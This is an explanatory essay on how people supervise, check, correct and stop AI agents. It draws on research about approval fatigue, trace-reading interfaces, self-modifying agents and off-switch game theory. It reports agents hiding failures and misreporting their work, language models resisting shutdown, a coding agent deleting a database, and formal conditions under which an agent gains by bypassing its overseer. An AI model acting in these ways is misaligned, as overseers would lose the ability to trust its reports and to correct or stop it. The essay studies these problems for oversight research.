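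Another option is deliberate friction, which makes people think before they can accept. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 students AI suggestions for improving their own research proposals. Half of the suggestions contained deliberate flaws, such as invented references. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only had to choose, and they accepted sound suggestions no less often. However, many of the justifications were superficial, and students revising their own work have more reason to engage than someone approving their hundredth command.

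Other studies of such measures have found mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which automation bias fell more reliably when people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's than when they were given explanations. It also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forms of friction failed. Simply slowing people down seems to do little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms.

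Airports use a related method: they project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets improved detection of real ones, mainly when the two looked alike. The benefit is less certain in medicine, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having two people read each scan. A company could plant harmless fake commands among its approval prompts, much as Anthropic did to measure attention. This might help people spot a mass deletion, but it would do little for the planner, whose bad forecast doesn't resemble an attack.

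Demanding prompts are practical only if they are rare. At 33 seconds each, approving 5,000 actions in a month would take the planner 46 hours, while approving 30 deployments would take about 17 minutes. An automated reviewer and fixed limits should therefore handle the routine actions so that she can focus on deployments. Her prompt should show how the new model would change the shops' orders, next to the daily count of products that ran out. If strawberry orders were falling in the shops that sold out by noon, she would have a reason to refuse, provided she still knew enough about the forecasts to understand what the drop meant.

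## Can people check and take over work they did not do?

A planner who had built forecasts by hand for ten years would immediately find falling strawberry orders in June odd, but one who had only approved forecasts would have less to compare them with. Over time, the agent makes planners with only approval experience more likely, because it does the work that teaches people what a normal forecast looks like. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in chemical plants and aircraft long before language models existed.

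### The ironies of automation

The best-known account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examines industrial process control, where computers had taken over adjustments that operators used to make. Designers often regarded operators as unreliable and wanted to remove them. But designers could automate only the tasks they understood, so operators were left with an arbitrary set of the remaining tasks and little support for doing them.

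The tasks left to operators were mainly monitoring the automation and taking over when it failed. An operator needs practised control skills to steady a plant and an understanding of the process to diagnose the fault, and both fade without use. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's reasoning that something has probably already gone wrong when an operator takes over, so the plant needs unusual actions and the operator has to be more skilled than usual.

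Monitoring also takes skill. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point, unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. Bainbridge also raised a problem that applies directly to forecasting. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions by making them again and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

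Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the most investment in operator training.

The argument only partly applies to agents. A later commentary with the same title, *Ironies of automation* (2020), notes that Bainbridge assumed people had previously done every automated task, whereas many of today's systems never had a manual version. A planner hired next year would have no forecasting skill to lose. She would resemble the later generations of operators Bainbridge worried about, who would have to supervise a plant they had never run.

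### Knowing what is going on

A person can lose track of a system in minutes, much faster than the months or years it takes to lose a skill. Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. The planner has only the first of these if she knows that forecast error fell by 8% this week, but not why it fell or what the shops will order next week.

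Endsley gives a possible example from aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, perhaps because the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. If so, the autopilot followed their instruction correctly, but they misunderstood which instruction they had given.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how well people take over from automation. Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. Its role ranged from none, through giving advice and making decisions the person could veto, to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

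People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Under full automation, people still noticed the basic facts but understood less about what those facts meant for the task. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working through the problem to passively receiving an answer.

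That result suggests a compromise in which the person keeps part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a follow-up that compared several ways of dividing the work. Performance on normal trials improved when the machine carried out decisions, but people then recovered less well when the automation failed. A company that picks the arrangement with the best everyday results may therefore pick one in which people recover poorly from a breakdown.

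Researchers who study automated cars distinguish how fast drivers take over from how well they do it. In a driving-simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds switched off a car's automation either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals, which they could predict. In both conditions, though, they took about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

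The planner can pause her agent in a second, and a log would record that as a quick intervention. But if she then has to choose which of yesterday's 14 models to restore, how well she chooses depends on how much of the run she can reconstruct. Unlike a moving car, the software can wait while she decides, but the shops still have to place their orders by the evening.

Endsley later combined these findings in a model of human-autonomy system oversight. When automation is more reliable, people trust it more and turn their attention to other work. They also take less part in the task, so they understand less of what the system is doing and become worse at noticing failures and stepping in. Good displays and a continuing role in the task can offset some of this loss. Endsley calls the remaining difficulty the automation conundrum.

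Making a system more reliable can still reduce harm, even if people then check it less carefully. Suppose a forecasting system produces ten bad forecasts a year and the planner catches eight, so two reach the shops. An improved version produces one a year, but the planner now pays less attention and has only a 30% chance of catching it. On average, 0.7 bad forecasts a year reach the shops, which is still fewer than two. The improvement would make things worse only if the remaining failures were about three times as damaging as the old ones. They could be, since the failures that remain after years of improvement may well be the strange ones.

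### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and also argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires.

Their argument starts with the workload of the user, who has to do her own work and also check that the agent is acting safely. To check properly, she has to keep track of the agent's plan, the tools it has used, what it has changed and what it may do next. Few people can keep that up, so they fall back on quick judgements, with the approval fatigue and automation bias already described. Users also do less of the searching, comparing and doubting that used to keep their judgement in practice, because they now leave that work to the agent. Beginners may never acquire that judgement. Experts are most at risk just outside their own field,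 such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful. This could happen whenever developers treat approval as a measure of correctness, even if none of them intend it.

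They propose six groups of remedies. The last column shows what each might mean for the planner.

| Remedy | What it involves | The planner's version |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | She writes down the strawberry orders she expects |
| Decision design | Saving people's attention for choices that need judgement | She reviews one complete deployment, not every command |
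| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, or planting known errors | A colleague slips in a forecast with a deliberate fault |
| Training and exercises | Regularly doing the task without AI | She builds one forecast by hand each quarter |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two planners review in alternate weeks |
| Role design | Choosing reviewers who have the expertise and gain nothing from approving | The person who signs off has no target for forecast error |

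Some of these measures, including breaks, rotation and planted errors, keep working even after a reviewer's judgement has worsened. Others have drawbacks, which Mitchell and colleagues partly acknowledge. Tracking how long employees spend on each review is workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the window open. Practising without AI also uses up some of the time that delegation saved.

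The loss of awareness is well established for automation in general, but the evidence for agents is less direct. For generative AI, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of over-reliance and a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study is far from showing that anyone became worse at finding an agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues' closest evidence on agents is a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but people might take them on their first day, so they do not show that supervision gets worse over time. The rest of the evidence is mostly self-reports from people who find the work numbing. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that followed agent supervisors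 over months and measured whether they caught fewer errors at the end. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new ones is weak evidence against such a decline.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. That is a good reason to expect slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that skills are deteriorating now. The practical case for the remedies doesn't really depend on such deterioration, because a planner who never understood the forecasts needs the same help as one who has forgotten.

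Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but warn that explanations can mislead people and that no interface makes up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise. Several teams have now built such tools and tested them with people.

### Making a long run readable

The raw record of even a small task is hard to read through. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a team of five agents had to name the two cities farthest apart from west to east among the birthplaces of American presidents. To produce an answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

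*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that sorts an agent's trace into a timeline, a feed of actions, the files produced and a technical log. Eight people used it and an older dashboard to study traces from two research tasks, one of them training a program to classify medical images. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace, such as how the agent had spent its time or what files it had made. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and got 93% right instead of 80%. Without one participant who scored 50% with the older dashboard, its average would have been about 84%.

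The speed gain is useful, but the trace contained the answer to every question, and the quiz showed people where to look. Looking up which data the agent used is easier than deciding whether it should have used them.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed *Atlas* more at the second kind of question. They first interviewed 12 researchers whose agents worked for anywhere from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another found that one faulty line of code had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

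Atlas displays an agent's run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each supplied two research questions of their own. Agents worked on each question for 84 minutes on average and returned about 170 items, mostly papers but also hypotheses, experiments and findings. The researchers then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run with Atlas and the other with an ordinary chat window and file viewer.

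Participants rated Atlas higher than the chat window for understanding the agent's decisions (a median of 6.0 against 3.8), and their median workload was lower (8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale). The chat window contained the same information about rejected directions, but people struggled to find it in a long narrative. Some participants found the two interfaces equally useful for judging the quality of the findings. Suh and colleagues say that these ratings do not establish that people checked the work more accurately.

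*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, people used Magentic-UI on the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier. They finished with the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of the price of aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

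The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. People recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People's explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little except the process.

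For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace, and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. Their published percentages and averages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
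|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Right answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new interface. They found errors somewhat faster, though with so few participants this could be chance, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they missed. One likely reason is the checklist's rows of green ticks. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

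Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task again themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. The planner can't check the agent's work this way, because repeating a month of it would take her longer than a month.

### What agents leave out

A tidier display can't help much if the agent's account is incomplete. In one run of the pizza task, the agent had added three items to the basket, according to the log. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. During a week-long trial of Atlas, a researcher concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the decision tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data set.

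Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid such failures from their users by substituting a different source for one they couldn't reach, reporting unsupported results, or making up files. Whether the cause is deception or a poor summary, the reader learns that the work is finished but not what problems the agent had along the way.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex did not disclose the main issue in any of five research tasks that Sun and colleagues adapted from problems documented in real agent workflows. In one, a score had improved because test data had leaked into training. In another, a check on an outside service had passed by reusing a saved response instead of contacting the service. The agent had also compared a new method with an old one after giving them unequal amounts of searching. When Sun and colleagues added a procedure that made Codex review its plan, its changes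 of approach and its evidence, it disclosed the issue in all five. The researchers chose the cases, so the results don't show how often agents omit such issues. They do suggest that asking for the right kind of review can get agents to disclose them.

The same team's benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether AI models could do this review for a person. In one part, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to working software that altered its behaviour but still passed the existing tests. For example, one change made the software score an answer by how close its meaning was to the right answer, instead of requiring an exact match. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1 for understanding what had changed.

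A third part uses 100 real coding sessions in which a developer later objected to something the agent had done. The models saw each session only up to the objection and had to identify the choice that needed the developer's attention. The best score for matching the actual objection was about 0.52. Three of the models, reading the original record, did worse on longer sessions, pointing to at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third and 42% of the longest third. Organising the record into a graph of actions and their results raised the figure for the longest third to about 53%.

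No people took part in these tests, so it is still unknown whether a developer would make better decisions with such a monitor. For now, the planner could use one to find questions to ask, but she could conclude little when it flagged nothing.

### The right number from the wrong method

Passi and Singh, working with the research institute Data & Society, studied the problem by observing a computational biology laboratory whose members were deliberately looking for it. The laboratory tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine scientific work. Its members write a task, let an agent attempt it, and then examine the results and the trace.

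Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what an agent does. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. In one task, the goal was to measure how fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average speed for each fly, then average those speeds across the group.

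An automatic check passed the agent's tidy file because its numbers fell within the permitted margin. The team found only by reviewing the steps that the agent had measured one fly and used it to represent all of them. The lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers were within the margin because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

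The method was right by luck and could fail on the next batch. If three flies move at 10, 20 and 30 millimetres per second, using the middle one gives the correct average of 20, but using either of the others gives an answer that is off by half. The method also discards the variation between flies, which a biologist needs to know whether the light had any effect. Someone who checked only the answer would have learned to trust the method despite these flaws.

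Passi and Singh sort oversight into three practices. Auditing means reconstructing the agent's actions once it has finished, which is how the team caught the substitute fly. Monitoring means watching for problems during the run. Steering means setting the instructions, permissions and limits beforehand.

The lead researcher monitored the work using a simple graph instead of a full record. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so when the line for one leg rises, the line for the other should fall. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But the graph can still look right when the labels are wrong. For example, the laboratory uses one programming language that counts video frames from 0 and another that counts from 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame.

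Steering also involves a trade-off over how much of the method to put in the instruction, which the team argued about. With a short instruction, the agent had to fill the gaps itself, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. A very detailed instruction could supply so much of the solution that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability, and writing one takes much of the effort that delegation is meant to save.

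For any of these practices to work, Passi and Singh argue, people need four things:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail
- observation of what it is actually doing
- control over what it may do
- the ability to intervene in time

The fourth depends on the other three, since a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems examined, developers had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. A person without the first three may still be blamed when something goes wrong.

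This evidence comes from one laboratory whose job is to find agents' mistakes, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works should not count as independent support for each other. The fly case still shows how a check on the final number can pass while the work behind it is wrong.

Other scientists have had similar experiences. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology. In one, an agent rewrote a statistics program to run two to twenty times faster. The first version contained errors that were hard to see in its output, including a setting the agent had inverted. The researchers found a second bug only when they ran the program on thousands of artificial data sets with known correct results. The leader of another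 project never let the models judge their own accuracy and built a separate set of tests. These are the participants' own accounts of projects they completed, so failed attempts may be missing.

The planner can get around Bainbridge's difficulty by testing the agent on problems whose answers she already knows, because she doesn't have to forecast better than the agent to do this. She could invent a shop that stocks only 60 punnets of strawberries a day when customers want 100, so its records would show sales of 60. If she gave the agent's method those records and the time the shelf emptied each day, and it forecast demand of 60, she would know that it had confused sales with demand. The test would take an afternoon, and she wouldn't have to read the trace. She would have to repeat it whenever the agent changed its method, which could be every night.

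## Can a system that keeps learning be corrected and stopped?

The planner's approvals go out of date as quickly as her tests, because she approves one version and the agent may replace it overnight. Forbidding the system to change would not prevent this, because a fixed system also goes out of date. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and menus. A new software version, a different operating system or a lower screen resolution cut the agents' success by up to 51%, although the agents themselves had not changed. An approval therefore holds only while both the system and its surroundings stay the same.

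### Updates that break what people have learned

People who work with a model for a while learn where it fails, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. If the developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, her decisions may get worse even though the software has improved.

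Bansal and colleagues tested this with paid online workers who sorted boxes as defective or sound, with advice from an AI helper called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned four cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer without Marvin. Always accepting the advice would also have earned them nothing on average, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin erred (on blue squares, for example).

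Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The workers saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas the planner finds out about a bad forecast days later, if at all.

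To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues take all the cases the old model got right and calculate the share that the new model also gets right. They trained models on 200 records, retrained them on 5,000, and found shares between 40% and 76%. The lowest share came from a model that predicted deaths in hospital, even though retraining had made that model better overall. Going from 200 records to 5,000 is a much bigger change than one night's retraining, so routine updates probably introduce fewer new errors.

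Developers can reduce the damage by adding a penalty during training for each new error on a case the old model got right. A small penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, but a large one can reduce it a lot. Counting these new errors would also be a useful check before release, and would give developers a number to use when following the 2019 guideline to update cautiously. Suppose the planner knows that the forecasts are poor on bank holidays and corrects those by hand. A list of products that the old model forecast well and the new one doesn't would show her which other forecasts to check.

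### Criteria and goals that move

People's standards change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were grading the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading it, which the researchers call criteria drift. An acceptance test may therefore be out of date within days, even if the agent hasn't changed. After a week of wasted strawberries, the planner may decide that unsold crates matter more than she thought. She should then regrade some of the forecasts she has already passed.

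An agent's working goal can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an explicit goal, then exposed them to competing goals during long runs. Every model drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Models have improved a great deal since then, but an agent working for a month can produce far more text than that.

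These tests changed only the text given to the model, but training can change the model itself, and Xue and colleagues show how little human involvement that now needs. Their agent explores a program, another model writes practice tasks suited to the agent's current ability, and an automatic judge scores the agent's attempts. Training then adjusts the agent towards whatever scored well. Success rates rose by 3 to 29 percentage points on the programs it practised with, and it did not get worse at others.

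People supplied none of the training data, but they checked the judge's verdicts and a sample of 144 practice tasks. They agreed with 93% of the verdicts and found 94% of the tasks valid. The other 7% of verdicts would matter little if the errors were random, but if the judge consistently accepts a certain kind of bad work, training will teach the agent to produce it. The tests measure only success at tasks, so they wouldn't reveal whether the agent had also become more willing to exceed its instructions.

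### A system that edits its own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes an improvement and programs it into a new version of itself.

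| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which agent to modify next | A fixed rule that the agents cannot edit |
| What to change | The agent itself |
| Whether to keep the new version | An automatic check that it runs and can still edit code |
| How good the new version is | Automatic tests on 10 tasks, then 50 more, then another 140 for the strongest |
| What counts as good | People, who chose the tests |
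| Where the agents run, and for how long | People, who set up an isolated environment and time limits |
| Whether anything looks harmful | People, who monitored scores and code changes |

The task counts are for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems, up from 20% for the original. The language model inside the agents stayed the same. The agents improved the code around it, for example by adding a more precise editing tool and a step that makes several attempts at a problem and chooses the best.

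The best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored lower than their parents. A reviewer who rejected every change that lowered the score would have cut off the line that led to the best agent, which is a problem for oversight that relies on a person approving each change. Reviewing a whole line of versions makes more sense here, and it is possible because the archive keeps a record of every change.

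The scores measure only coding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could make an unwanted tendency stronger with each generation. They found no harmful behaviour in this run. They suggest giving such a system one part that it cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and could halt it.

### When an interruption becomes a lesson

Stopping a system once is fairly easy if someone controls the computer it runs on. Stopping it gets harder when the system learns from being stopped. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making actions more likely if they lead to high numerical rewards, and an interruption during this training can act as an unintended punishment.

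*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for the more important job of fetching one from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes fetched.

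Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task it is learning. While interrupted, the robot follows a substitute rule such as "stop moving". A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted again.

Some standard algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

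- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a delivery robot can take one of two routes, each with two legs. The short route earns 1 per leg, but half the time a person stops the robot on the second leg, which then earns 0. The long route earns 0.9 per leg, and nobody stops the robot.

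| | Short route | Long route | Route the robot learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 | Short |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 | Long |

Q-learning uses the value of carrying on, the best action on the second leg, even on days when the robot had to stop. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually took, so interruptions lower its estimate and the robot learns to avoid the place where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by making Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

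The guarantee requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, and a person who always stopped it at the same place would prevent that. The proof therefore lets the stop button fail at a rate that falls gradually towards zero. The failure probability at step t can be, for example, c/log t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, a press fails about 14% of the time at step 1,000 and still 7% of the time at step one million. A smaller c reduces those figures, but the design is still unsuitable for an emergency stop.

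Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating values, can easily be made safe in this way. This question matters more now that developers use such methods to train language model agents. In the method that Xue and colleagues use, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group. Suppose three of four attempts finish and receive a reward of 1, while a person stops the fourth, which receives 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each finished attempt scores about +0.58 and the stopped one −1.73. Training then makes every action in the stopped attempt less likely. If the person stopped that attempt because the agent sent a message admitting a doubt, the agent becomes less likely to send such messages.

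Orseau and Armstrong warn that the obvious fix, deleting the stopped attempts from the training data, is likely to introduce its own bias. If people stop the warehouse robot whenever it rains, the remaining records contain only dry trips, so going outside looks better than it is.

Sometimes the agent should learn from an interruption. If the planner stops a deployment because the forecast is wrong, the agent needs to learn that the forecast was wrong without also learning to deploy when she is away and can't stop it. An algorithm that ignores interruptions won't learn to avoid her, but it won't learn about the forecast error either.

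### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's decision to switch a robot off as evidence about what she wants. The robot is designed to benefit her but is uncertain about what she values. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting immediately represents any way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch.

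Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to its human overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by waiting for her decision and leaving her able to switch it off.

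This works because her decision depends on the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

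Now suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. When gains and losses are equal and the robot thinks the action is probably good, waiting is better only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own probability of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

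People who approve an agent's actions err much more often than that, but mostly by approving too much. In this model, only wrong refusals give the robot a reason to bypass the person overseeing it. Someone who allows everything provides no protection, but she gives the robot no reason to bypass her, because waiting leads to the same outcome as acting. A planner who blocks good forecasts out of caution would therefore weaken the robot's incentive to wait for approval more than one who clicks "approve" without reading.

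Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can work out the right action and the toddler's judgement is poor. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible. Such a robot would be easy to correct but not very useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

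The off-switch game covers one decision and makes the person the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if a robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

### Where the argument breaks down

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that the incentive may be small. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5, because she would refuse in the one case in ten where she dislikes the hotel. By the same arithmetic, if the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by booking without asking.

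Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. The proof assumes an agent that maximises average value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. Making an agent cautious in this way, even for safety, could therefore make it less willing to ask.

Even a person who never makes a mistake may know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant about to run code that deletes some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely.

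| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, since the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with the new system should agree. The average result is 1. The assistant can raise the average to 7/4 by asking only about new-version code and running old-version code without asking, because old-version code can at worst fail harmlessly.

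If the assistant could tell the user which version the code was for, the user would allow the two good combinations and refuse the other two, for an average of 2. Always asking would then be best. This is a strong argument for including the relevant evidence in approval prompts. But partial improvements are less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user somewhat more information, or letting the user and the assistant exchange a limited message, can make it best for the assistant to ask less often.

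*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises probably the most serious objection for engineers. The robot defers because its programmers described the person's possible values correctly, apart from some details it still has to learn. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a sign error makes a possible loss of 50 look like a gain. A robot with the error expects a gain no matter what the person says, so it has no reason to obey her. The loss is real in 5% of all cases, which makes the average loss 2.5. Nothing the robot can do is worth more than 2, so on average the person would be better off without it.

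A hard-wired shutdown command restores a positive result, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situation in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. Making shutdown exactly as valuable as carrying on fails if the robot can gain even slightly by dismantling the switch, perhaps by reusing its parts. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small component that engineers can verify.

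Other work proposes different changes to the agent's goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most agents will treat their goal as settled, so the off-switch argument would not apply to them. It points to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such agents would not need to be uncertain about their goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, summed over time, can satisfy all five of the usual criteria for an agent that accepts correction. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety requirements.

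It is uncertain how much any of this applies to language models because, as Neth notes, nothing in their design obviously corresponds to maximising an average value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes tests in which some language models did resist shutdown. Most did so more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

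### Pausing, halting and rolling back

Companies are now working on both external controls and training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The control is outside the model, so it does not depend on what the model has learned about being stopped, which fits Carey's advice. A 35-second halt is fast for a month-long run, but it would have been too slow to stop the coding agent that deleted a company's database in about nine seconds. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and give the order.

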